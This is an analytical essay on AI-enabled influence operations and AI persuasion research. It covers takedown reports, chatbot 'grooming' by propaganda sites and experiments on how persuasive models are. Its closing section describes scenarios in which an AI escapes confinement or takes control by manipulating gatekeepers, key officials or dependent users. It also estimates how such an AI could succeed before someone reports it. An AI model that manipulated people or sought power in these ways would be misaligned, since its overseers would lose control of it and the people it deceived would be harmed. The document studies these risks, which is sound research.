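Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an operation that seemed to seek sustained engagement rather than a mass audience. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and used each one's political profile to decide whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. According to the report, the personas promoted moderate political views and engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their content went viral.

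Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new measures "centered around relationship building and community integration", to use alongside the Breakout Scale. A persona that spends a year in a gardening group, posting mostly about gardening and occasionally about taxes, might earn the trust that A2Z's accounts lacked. It would still fall in Category One of the scale, because it would stay in one community on one platform.

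The figure of tens of thousands counts accounts that the personas approached, and a single like on a stranger's post could count as contact. If the total was 30,000, each of 100 personas had contact with an average of only 300 people. Anthropic did not report how many people replied, came back for a second conversation or trusted a persona. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the operator built relationships or only tried to.

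### Measures beyond the Breakout Scale

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, responds to Anthropic's call. To cover operations that can succeed without going viral, its framework includes individual interactions between people and AI, integration into communities, and information inherent to the models. The April 2025 personas were an attempt at community integration, and propaganda that ends up in a chatbot's answers is an example of information in the models.

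Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case of individual interaction. People whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic could tell, the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

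Anthropic placed this operation in Category Two because its public content stayed on the group's own media and supporting accounts. That rating follows the scale's rules but doesn't count the conversations. In the chain from content to action, *R* was tiny, but *a* and *t* may have been close to one, because the contacts were talking to someone they thought they knew. A persuasive message would have had a much better chance of working there than in a comment section. Whether the conversations changed anyone's mind is unknown.

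The same report also assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an actor's activity. Anthropic introduces this approach for hacking, where the results are easier to observe. In one case, attackers took about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems. For influence operations, Anthropic still uses the Breakout Scale.

Speed, scale and depth could still describe influence operations too. One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for video livestreams, which is a large gain in scale. Copying the activist's style from thousands of posts is a gain in depth. But these gains describe the operator's work, and the Bangladeshi operation would score just as highly on scale if nobody had watched the livestreams. Calculating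 uplift also requires estimating what the operator would have achieved without AI, which investigators can't observe.

None of these measures tests whether anyone's beliefs changed. A person can talk to a persona for months and keep the same opinions. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compared six ways of assessing disinformation, including the Breakout Scale, and found that most don't clearly separate potential impact from actual impact. Researchers often have to study human subjects to show that attitudes changed, as they do in experiments on AI persuasion. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that Nimmo co-wrote, argues that it is extremely hard to design good policy without a way to measure generative AI's material effects.

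### Threats with an audience of one

Intimidation can change what people do without persuading them of anything. The Chinese user's status reports described operators who posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. If the dissident then stopped speaking out, the operation succeeded with a single reader, even though no platform would have recorded any engagement.

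Other tactics were more visible. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a living activist, and Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023. Operators also said they had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and set up dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that copies of it appeared in search results, but could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

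Engagement counts are misleading here because successful intimidation leads to fewer posts. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Brett Benson (2026) warns that AI can now profile individuals at scale and flag potential threats so authorities can suppress them before dissent emerges. There might then be no public argument to count.

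Even so, Hui's account and those of two other targets were still active at the end of November 2025. These threats are also frightening mostly because they come from a state that can arrest people and put up posters near their families' homes. AI helped with profiling, translation and paperwork, according to the user, but the fear the threats cause is not evidence that AI writes persuasively. The intimidation shows that an operation can do serious harm with almost no reach, but it is much weaker evidence that AI has been persuading people unnoticed.

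### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

Operators who can't attract readers may still reach people through a chatbot those people already use. In 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, now usually called the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles that year. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, describes the network's apparent main purpose as flooding the data that AI models learn from, a tactic called LLM grooming. The model's developers filtered the network out of their training data.

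NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether this was working. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, by its researchers Sadeghi and Blachez, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The chatbots gave no answer on the claim in another 18%, according to Euromaidan Press, and refuted it in the rest.

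A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported a very different result. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the citation to support the claim. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers think these gaps, which they call "data voids", explain the citations better than successful grooming does. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure questions and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

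Later studies differ just as widely. Euronews (2026) reported that Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian front founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* used only questions for which it had already found a data void.

| Study | Test | Result |
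|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Pravda network claims, ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 (InternetUA) | 50 claims, five models, 3,000 answers | About 17% supported or amplified the claim, 52% refuted it |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Data-void questions, two models, 128 answers each | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

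Much of the spread in results comes from the choice of questions and the definition of "repeating" a claim. The last study counts an answer as repetition even if it attributes the claim to Russia's defence ministry and adds that nobody has confirmed it, though such an answer would hardly mislead a careful reader. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard researchers to ask chatbots 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives, and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

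These percentages also don't show how many people see the propaganda, because ordinary users seldom ask about obscure Russian claims. Suppose a chatbot answers 500 million questions a day, one in 10,000 touches on a data void, and 20% of its answers to those questions present a false claim as true. That comes to 10,000 misleading answers a day, or one in 50,000. A2Z's accounts could never have matched that number. The user has also asked for the information, and may trust the chatbot more than a stranger on X.

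It is less clear that the articles cause the problem. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites almost disappeared from its search results, but Claude agreed with the disputed claims about as often as before. The test covered only 34 pairs of answers. If the result holds up, the operators may be gaining less from their millions of articles than their critics fear. The Pravda network also mostly republishes material from Russian state media and officials, so it is more a test of a new means of distribution than of AI's ability to write persuasively.

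### Would hidden success leave traces?

An operation that secretly changed millions of minds should leave some evidence in opinion polls, election results or leaked documents. This is the best reply to the claim that the takedown reports miss the most important influence, but it works better for some kinds of influence than others.

Polls would reveal a large, sudden change in opinion, but they are poor at detecting a small one. Suppose an operation moves support for a policy from 50% to 50.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a pollster would have to question about 157,000 people before the operation and as many again afterwards. A typical national poll has around 1,000 respondents. Even polls large enough to detect the change would not show what caused it. Election results don't isolate the cause either, because they combine the effects of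 the economy, the candidates and other factors, so a half-point shift can decide a close race without looking unusual.

Leaks are more informative because contractors like to boast. If GoLaxy had secretly swung an election, it would have had every reason to tell potential clients, but Ohlberg found that its files described struggles with Facebook accounts and funding. According to International Intrigue, Bloomberg obtained leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked unit that describe 200,000 German web pages designed to influence AI sources. That figure measures output, as the contractors' post counts do. The Chinese user's reports, written for superiors, recorded very little engagement. None of this material documents AI secretly changing public opinion on a large scale.

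Only a few such leaks exist, and they come from organisations with many employees and poor security. A small team that used AI agents for most of the work would have fewer people who could leak. Lawfare also reports that detection has become harder as platforms have cut back the teams that look for fake accounts. The lack of evidence therefore makes large, repeated successes unlikely, but it can't rule out small ones.

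Low reach is even weaker evidence about private influence. If an official changes a decision after months of messages from someone posing as a friend, the change would not show up in a poll, and the official may never find out about the deception. Neither the takedown reports nor the leaks can show how often that happens.

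## How much AI changes minds when people do pay attention

Researchers can study persuasion separately from distribution by paying people to listen. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a model that tries to change their view, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group has a neutral conversation instead. Everyone in the treatment group took in the message, so the difference between the groups directly measures its persuasive effect, which can't be measured from takedown reports.

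Most of these experiments report their results in points on a scale from 0 to 100. A 10-point effect is the average change, not the percentage of people who switched sides. Every participant may have moved by 10 points, or one in five may have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move.

### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British participants. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average version tested moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. This larger effect may be partly because opponents have more room to move, but one wouldn't expect it if political messages worked mainly on people who already agreed with them.

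In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion on a harder subject, the choice between candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, and one arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to Science in Poland, this is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reported. David Rand, a senior author of this study and the one on 707 issues, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change.

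The American figures still fit the older evidence that voters there are hard to move on candidates they know well. A chatbot moved them by two to four points, which is more than an advertisement did but far less than a change of sides. On policy questions, where many people have weaker views, the effects are several times larger.

Earlier experiments had suggested that AI-written propaganda persuades people who read it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to imitate articles from real covert campaigns. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original article and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. The same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had some 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with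 GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

At least for people who agree to read or talk, these results contradict line 3 of the disputed inference, the claim that AI persuasion is weak. In 2020, a model much weaker than those in the takedown reports could write almost as persuasively as professional propagandists, so an inability to write persuasive articles doesn't explain why the operations of 2024 and 2025 stayed small.

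### AI against motivated humans

AI makes an influence operation more persuasive only if the model persuades better than the people it would replace. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, or 9% of the scale's range. GPT-4 had no clear advantage without the facts, and human debaters did no better when they had them.

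Some of the 1,242 participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) took a ten-question quiz and earned more for correct answers. Others earned a bonus for persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62% when a human did. Claude's arguments for wrong answers therefore cost people money, though only small amounts and on questions where they may have had no firm opinion.

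Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points at the start, by roughly one point per question. After quiz takers had firmly rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, their compliance fell from 73% to 60%. There was no such drop with human persuaders. These results come from an exploratory analysis of a ten-question quiz, but they suggest that an AI that lies repeatedly to the same person may lose influence when the lies are easy to recognise.

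*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by several of the researchers who worked on the study of 707 issues, compared AI with much better human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, humans and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, argued for ten British policy positions in text chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. In most of the human groups, the best persuaders could win £1,000. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person.

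| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could be chance. No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

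Other researchers found no advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states offer residents. Among 5,198 participants, both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

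The models' instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues told Claude to listen, show understanding and build rapport, as good canvassers do, and in their first experiment it wrote a median of 258 words over the whole conversation. The models that beat the debaters were told to provide information and averaged 294 words per reply. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise traces much of the variation between studies to their context. A single figure for how persuasive AI is would therefore be misleading.

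### What makes a model persuasive

Bigger models are only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training makes a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size, but that OpenAI post-trained differently, were 3.5 points apart.

Training a model specifically to persuade helps more, and it doesn't require a large developer. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. An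 operator could do the same but would first need thousands of conversations with measured results.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence also works, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values and the listening techniques of canvassers had smaller effects than either. In general, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per claim.

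*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this explanation by holding the models to roughly human speed and length. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted models answered in under a second with replies more than five times as long. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and the models did only as well as the coached debaters. So today's models are about as persuasive as a top debater sentence for sentence, and they win by saying far more. But the experiment changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most.

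High Five's comments were about ten words long, too short for 37 claims. Most operators used AI for short posts that nobody answered, and so gave up the advantage that experiments have identified most clearly. Their articles are a fairer test of AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message alone still moved readers by about 7 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from interaction.

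The evidence on personalisation is also mixed, but most of it points to a small effect. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the study of 707 issues, personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The large gain in the debates of Salvi and colleagues comes from a much smaller sample, and plausible values range from 26% to 161%. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of those debates, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it would in longer messages. If the larger study is right, the psychological profiles that GoLaxy wanted to build would have made its messages only slightly more persuasive. But none of these experiments gave a model the information about a person that a friend or a long-used assistant would have.

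### More claims, less accuracy

Fact-checks of the conversations about the 707 issues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Claims were less accurate under the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most effective settings would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

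The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. The falsehoods may appear because a model that makes more claims runs out of solid ones. But participants couldn't tell the false claims from the true ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims had almost no connection with whether participants thought their partner had lied. Simon and Altay's evidence that people are good at spotting false news may not apply to a false claim in a long and mostly accurate argument.

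In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that gaps in models' knowledge can lead them to spread errors unevenly, even when researchers tell them to be truthful.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI offers little protection. In the experiment on college fees, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. A warning about persuasion may work better than a label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings shown before a conversation with a persuasive model helped protect participants. Some participants saw a general warning, and in one study a further group was also told that model's specific motives. A covert operator would not warn its targets, so the warning would have to come from a platform, a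 school or a government.

### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so these shifts may not matter outside a survey. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and farm animals. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. After a conversation of about seven minutes, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

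The version of the AI that gave facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, though still by 16 points. The AI raised signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

The chain from content to action, in which people act only after changing a belief, therefore needs correcting, because an AI can also get people to act on beliefs they already hold. An operation meant to draw a crowd to a demonstration could find sympathisers and give them a reason to turn up, without converting anyone. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss this kind of influence.

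AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though the sum at stake was trivial and the cause was popular.

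A manipulator would push people towards things that are bad for them, perhaps without giving good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example through guilt, fear or false urgency. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

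Gemini was more effective than the cards on most measures in public policy and finance, but on few in health. These results are odds ratios, so they don't translate directly into points. The comparison is also stricter than one with a neutral chat, because the cards were themselves persuasive. In the policy task, the version with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies and the other version in 9%, but their success didn't differ significantly. Manipulative tactics helped more in some of the finance and health tasks. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so findings from the rest of this literature, much of which relies on British and American volunteers, may not hold elsewhere.

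### How long the effects last

Several teams contacted their participants again.

| Study | Outcome | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (GPT-4o) | Views on political issues | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Chen and colleagues | Support for lower college fees | Five weeks | About 5 of 13 points |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Views on policy | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
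| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

One summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* gives a similar figure for the election experiments, with roughly a third of the effect left after more than a month. The results across studies are fairly consistent, with more than half the effect of one conversation disappearing within about a month and most of the rest within a year. The conspiracy experiment is the exception, perhaps because people are less likely to return to a factual belief once an argument has disproved it.

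Human persuaders' effects faded at least as fast, from 7.3 points to 0.4. Some effect remained after many months, which is also evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

An operator could try to time its conversations for the last weeks before a vote, or repeat them. Nobody has yet shown whether repeating them increases the persuasive effect or only restores the part that has faded. For an AI system to gain lasting influence over a population, the effects would need to build up.

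### Paid volunteers with little to lose

Almost everyone in these experiments had signed up for paid online surveys and agreed to a conversation. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found such volunteers more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through a social media advertisement. Survey participants also read the replies and heard only one side. In a real campaign, an opponent would answer, and a friend might point out a wrong statistic.

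Participants in these experiments gave up at most a signature, a quiz bonus or a few pounds. No ethics board would let researchers test whether a model can talk an employee into handing over an important password, so the experiments can't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuading people to act against their own serious interests.

Some features of the experiments may have made the AI less persuasive. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a covert operator would hide this. The conversations were also short, and participants had no history with the model. A trusted assistant might be more persuasive, but so might a human friend, and no experiment has compared the two.

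### Multiplying the effect by the audience

Chen and colleagues also measured the step that other experiments skip, by finding out how many people would talk to a persuasive chatbot in the first place. They advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, a share of 0.88%. For the effect, the researchers used the 5 percentage points that remained after five weeks in their first experiment. This figure is a share of people who came to support a policy, so it can go straight into the calculation:

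people contacted × share who take part × effect = people persuaded

8,253 × 0.88% × 5% ≈ 3.7

At the same rates, an advertisement that reached 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.15 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Case | Share who take part | Effect | People persuaded out of 130 million |
|---|---|---|---|
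| Figures from Chen and colleagues | 0.88% | 5 points | About 57,000 |
| AI twice as persuasive | 0.88% | 10 points | About 115,000 |
| One person in ten takes part | 10% | 5 points | 650,000 |
| Everyone takes part | 100% | 5 points | 6.5 million |

With an effect that political scientists would consider large, the advertisement thus persuades about one in 2,260 people who see it. Strong results in experiments and weak results in takedown reports can therefore both be right. This also fits the Fish Food tweets, where differences in audience explained far more than anything in the text.

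Chen and colleagues measured support for a policy on college fees for immigrants, but they count the 57,000 people as votes. That many votes could matter in a close election, but few voters choose a candidate because of this issue.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one person costs $48 to $74 with the chatbot and $100 with video advertisements on YouTube. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in real conditions, while advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs. They chose 1%, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts had suggested, as a cautious estimate because real campaigns often have almost no effect. The median expert suggested 14%. At that figure, an advertisement that costs 5 cents per viewing would persuade 0.7% of viewers, at about $7 per person persuaded, which is far less than the chatbot. The estimates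 therefore show that the chatbot might be competitive on cost, but they don't establish that it is cheaper.

The 0.88% applies to people who must leave what they are doing to talk politics with an unknown chatbot, so it would not apply to an assistant that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and whoever controls such a service doesn't need an advertisement to start the conversation. The share who take part would depend on how often users raise a subject on which the controller wants to influence them. The covert operators in the takedown reports did not control a service like this.

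### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Two cases come closer to real conditions. The first is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University linked it to a Russian operation. Wack and colleagues examined the site in *Generative Propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (not the study of influencers and consultants with the same main title). Most of the site's articles were copied from other outlets or rewritten from them with AI, and ran under the names of invented journalists. The operators placed more than a dozen fictional stories among them, including one that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Several of these stories spread widely.

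Wack and colleagues compared articles from before and after the site adopted AI. The site published more afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. AI therefore helped the operators publish more without making the articles less persuasive, as the GPT-3 experiment would predict. But the survey readers were again people researchers had asked to read the articles. A wider network of social media accounts and foreign outlets helped spread the false stories that travelled furthest, so their reach reflects distribution as well as content.

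The other case is an experiment that researchers at the University of Zurich ran in secret on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments. Some were written as if by invented people, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the comments changed users' stated views three to six times as often as human comments did. The forum's moderators and Reddit condemned the deception, and the researchers decided not to publish.

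These users weren't paid and didn't know they were in an experiment, so the result avoids two of the main weaknesses of the survey studies. But the draft never went through normal scientific review, and the forum rewards people for admitting that they have changed their minds, which makes its users unusually open to persuasion. The comments also combined AI writing with false life stories, so nobody can tell how much of their success came from the arguments and how much from readers' sympathy for the invented people.

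## Whether takeover by manipulation needs a mass audience

Propagandists need a large audience because most attempts to persuade fail. If only one person in 2,260 changes their mind, as in the advertising calculation above, changing the result of even a close vote takes millions of contacts. Most accounts of an AI gaining power through manipulation start instead with a few people who could each do a great deal for it, or with users who already consult it every day.

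### What the scenarios describe

In the classic account, the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that could help an AI take control, including hacking, strategic planning and "social manipulation". An AI could use social manipulation to recruit human helpers, to persuade its gatekeepers to release it from confinement, or to persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, Bostrom counts such an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

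In Bostrom's story, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret and finally acts in the open. It manipulates people mainly during the secret stage, when its audience is tiny. Bostrom thinks one easily influenced accomplice would probably be enough, and the AI might not need to persuade even that person if it could earn money online and pay for help. He also mentions hijacking political processes, but suggests this may be unnecessarily slow for an AI with better options.

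Bostrom adds that an AI that was good only at mathematics and programming could use those skills to acquire social skills. If so, the persuasiveness of today's models is weak evidence of what a later system could do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

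In a 2020 post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described "persuasion tools" such as recommendation feeds, software that works out which messages succeed, chatbots, and coaches that tell a human what to say next. Ideological groups would use these tools to win converts and keep members loyal. Kokotajlo expected slow progress and only a moderate decline in society's ability to reason together, but argued that small gains matter. For example, if a tool made an idea spread 10% better at each round of sharing, the idea would have almost seven times as many new carriers after 20 rounds.

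People run the tools in this scenario, so it doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own. When a reader questioned the words "AI takeover" in the post's title, Kokotajlo agreed they were a mistake. The post mainly describes a society that gets worse at noticing and solving its problems, including the problem of controlling AI.

Beth Barnes's 2021 post, which argued that the supply of personal attention limits persuasion, also proposed tests of whether an AI had succeeded at it. An AI assistant would pass if about half its users came to prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they couldn't check, and let it filter their news. A companion chatbot would pass if, after some months, about half its users had formed an emotional bond with it and it influenced their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Neither test requires the AI to win an argument. Barnes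 guessed that persuasion as a separate problem was about a tenth as serious as the standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, but also thought about a quarter of those standard scenarios would involve society-wide persuasion.

The best-known forecast came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He expected "superhuman persuasion well before" superhuman general intelligence, and warned of "very strange outcomes". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that events in 2025 proved him right. The experiments support the narrower claim that AI now beats elite debaters in text chats, mostly by making more points in the same time, but this is far from being able to persuade anyone of anything.

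Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said people gave too little attention to another worry, that AI models "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince them all of something without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, worried less because he had found as a professor that people are hard to persuade. Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right.

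### Four routes to power

These accounts contain four routes, which differ in how many people the AI must influence and how much.

| Route | Does it need mass reach? | Effect needed on each person | What the takedown record shows about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaying a public | Yes | Small, if it lasts or adds up | A good deal about unknown accounts, much less about popular assistants |
| Winning over a few key people | No | Large, because the person must do something costly or risky | Little, apart from some scams and forged messages |
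| Gradual reliance on AI advice | Not always, since one government or company might be enough | Small for each decision, over many decisions | Almost nothing |
| Emotional attachment | Only if the aim is political pressure | Strong and slow to build, but it may not change any opinion | Almost nothing, apart from romance scams |

The takedown record is most informative about the first route, the one Bostrom considered slow. An AI that relied on fake accounts would face the same obstacles the operators faced.

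An AI could also combine the routes. It might make an official attached to it first and reliant on it later, or use a few key people to get control of a service with a mass audience.

### When a few people are enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI would need only a small advantage over human persuaders if it targeted the right people. It calls the leaders of AI companies the first and most obvious targets, and says they are likely to be more susceptible than most because they tend to believe that AI will turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. This is speculation about character, and an executive can be very optimistic about AI and still insist on keeping control of it.

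How persuasive an AI has to be depends on how an organisation makes decisions. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning over each of five officials. If any one of them can grant what it wants, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five must agree, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The second figure assumes that the officials decide independently, which they would not do if they all took advice from the same AI system.

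Each failed attempt also risks exposing the AI, because the target may tell someone. Suppose each person an AI approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of reporting it. If the AI keeps approaching new people until one of them agrees or reports it, its chance of success is about 9%. An AI that fails with almost everyone it approaches can therefore still be dangerous, but organisations can lower the danger by making it easy to report odd requests.

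People often persuade each other by offering something in return. An employer can offer a salary and a friend can offer company, but an AI system has no money or social status of its own to give. This is a fair reason to doubt that clever wording alone would gain an AI much influence. However, an AI does have something to offer if it does valuable work for a company or helps a leader beat a rival.

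The takedown reports describe a few cases of individuals being influenced, such as the schools in Lima, the editors who accepted Bogus Bylines' articles and the victims of romance scams. But the schools and the editors gave up little, and human scammers did much of the manipulating in the romance scams. None of the cases shows that an AI could get a careful official to do something the official knew was dangerous.

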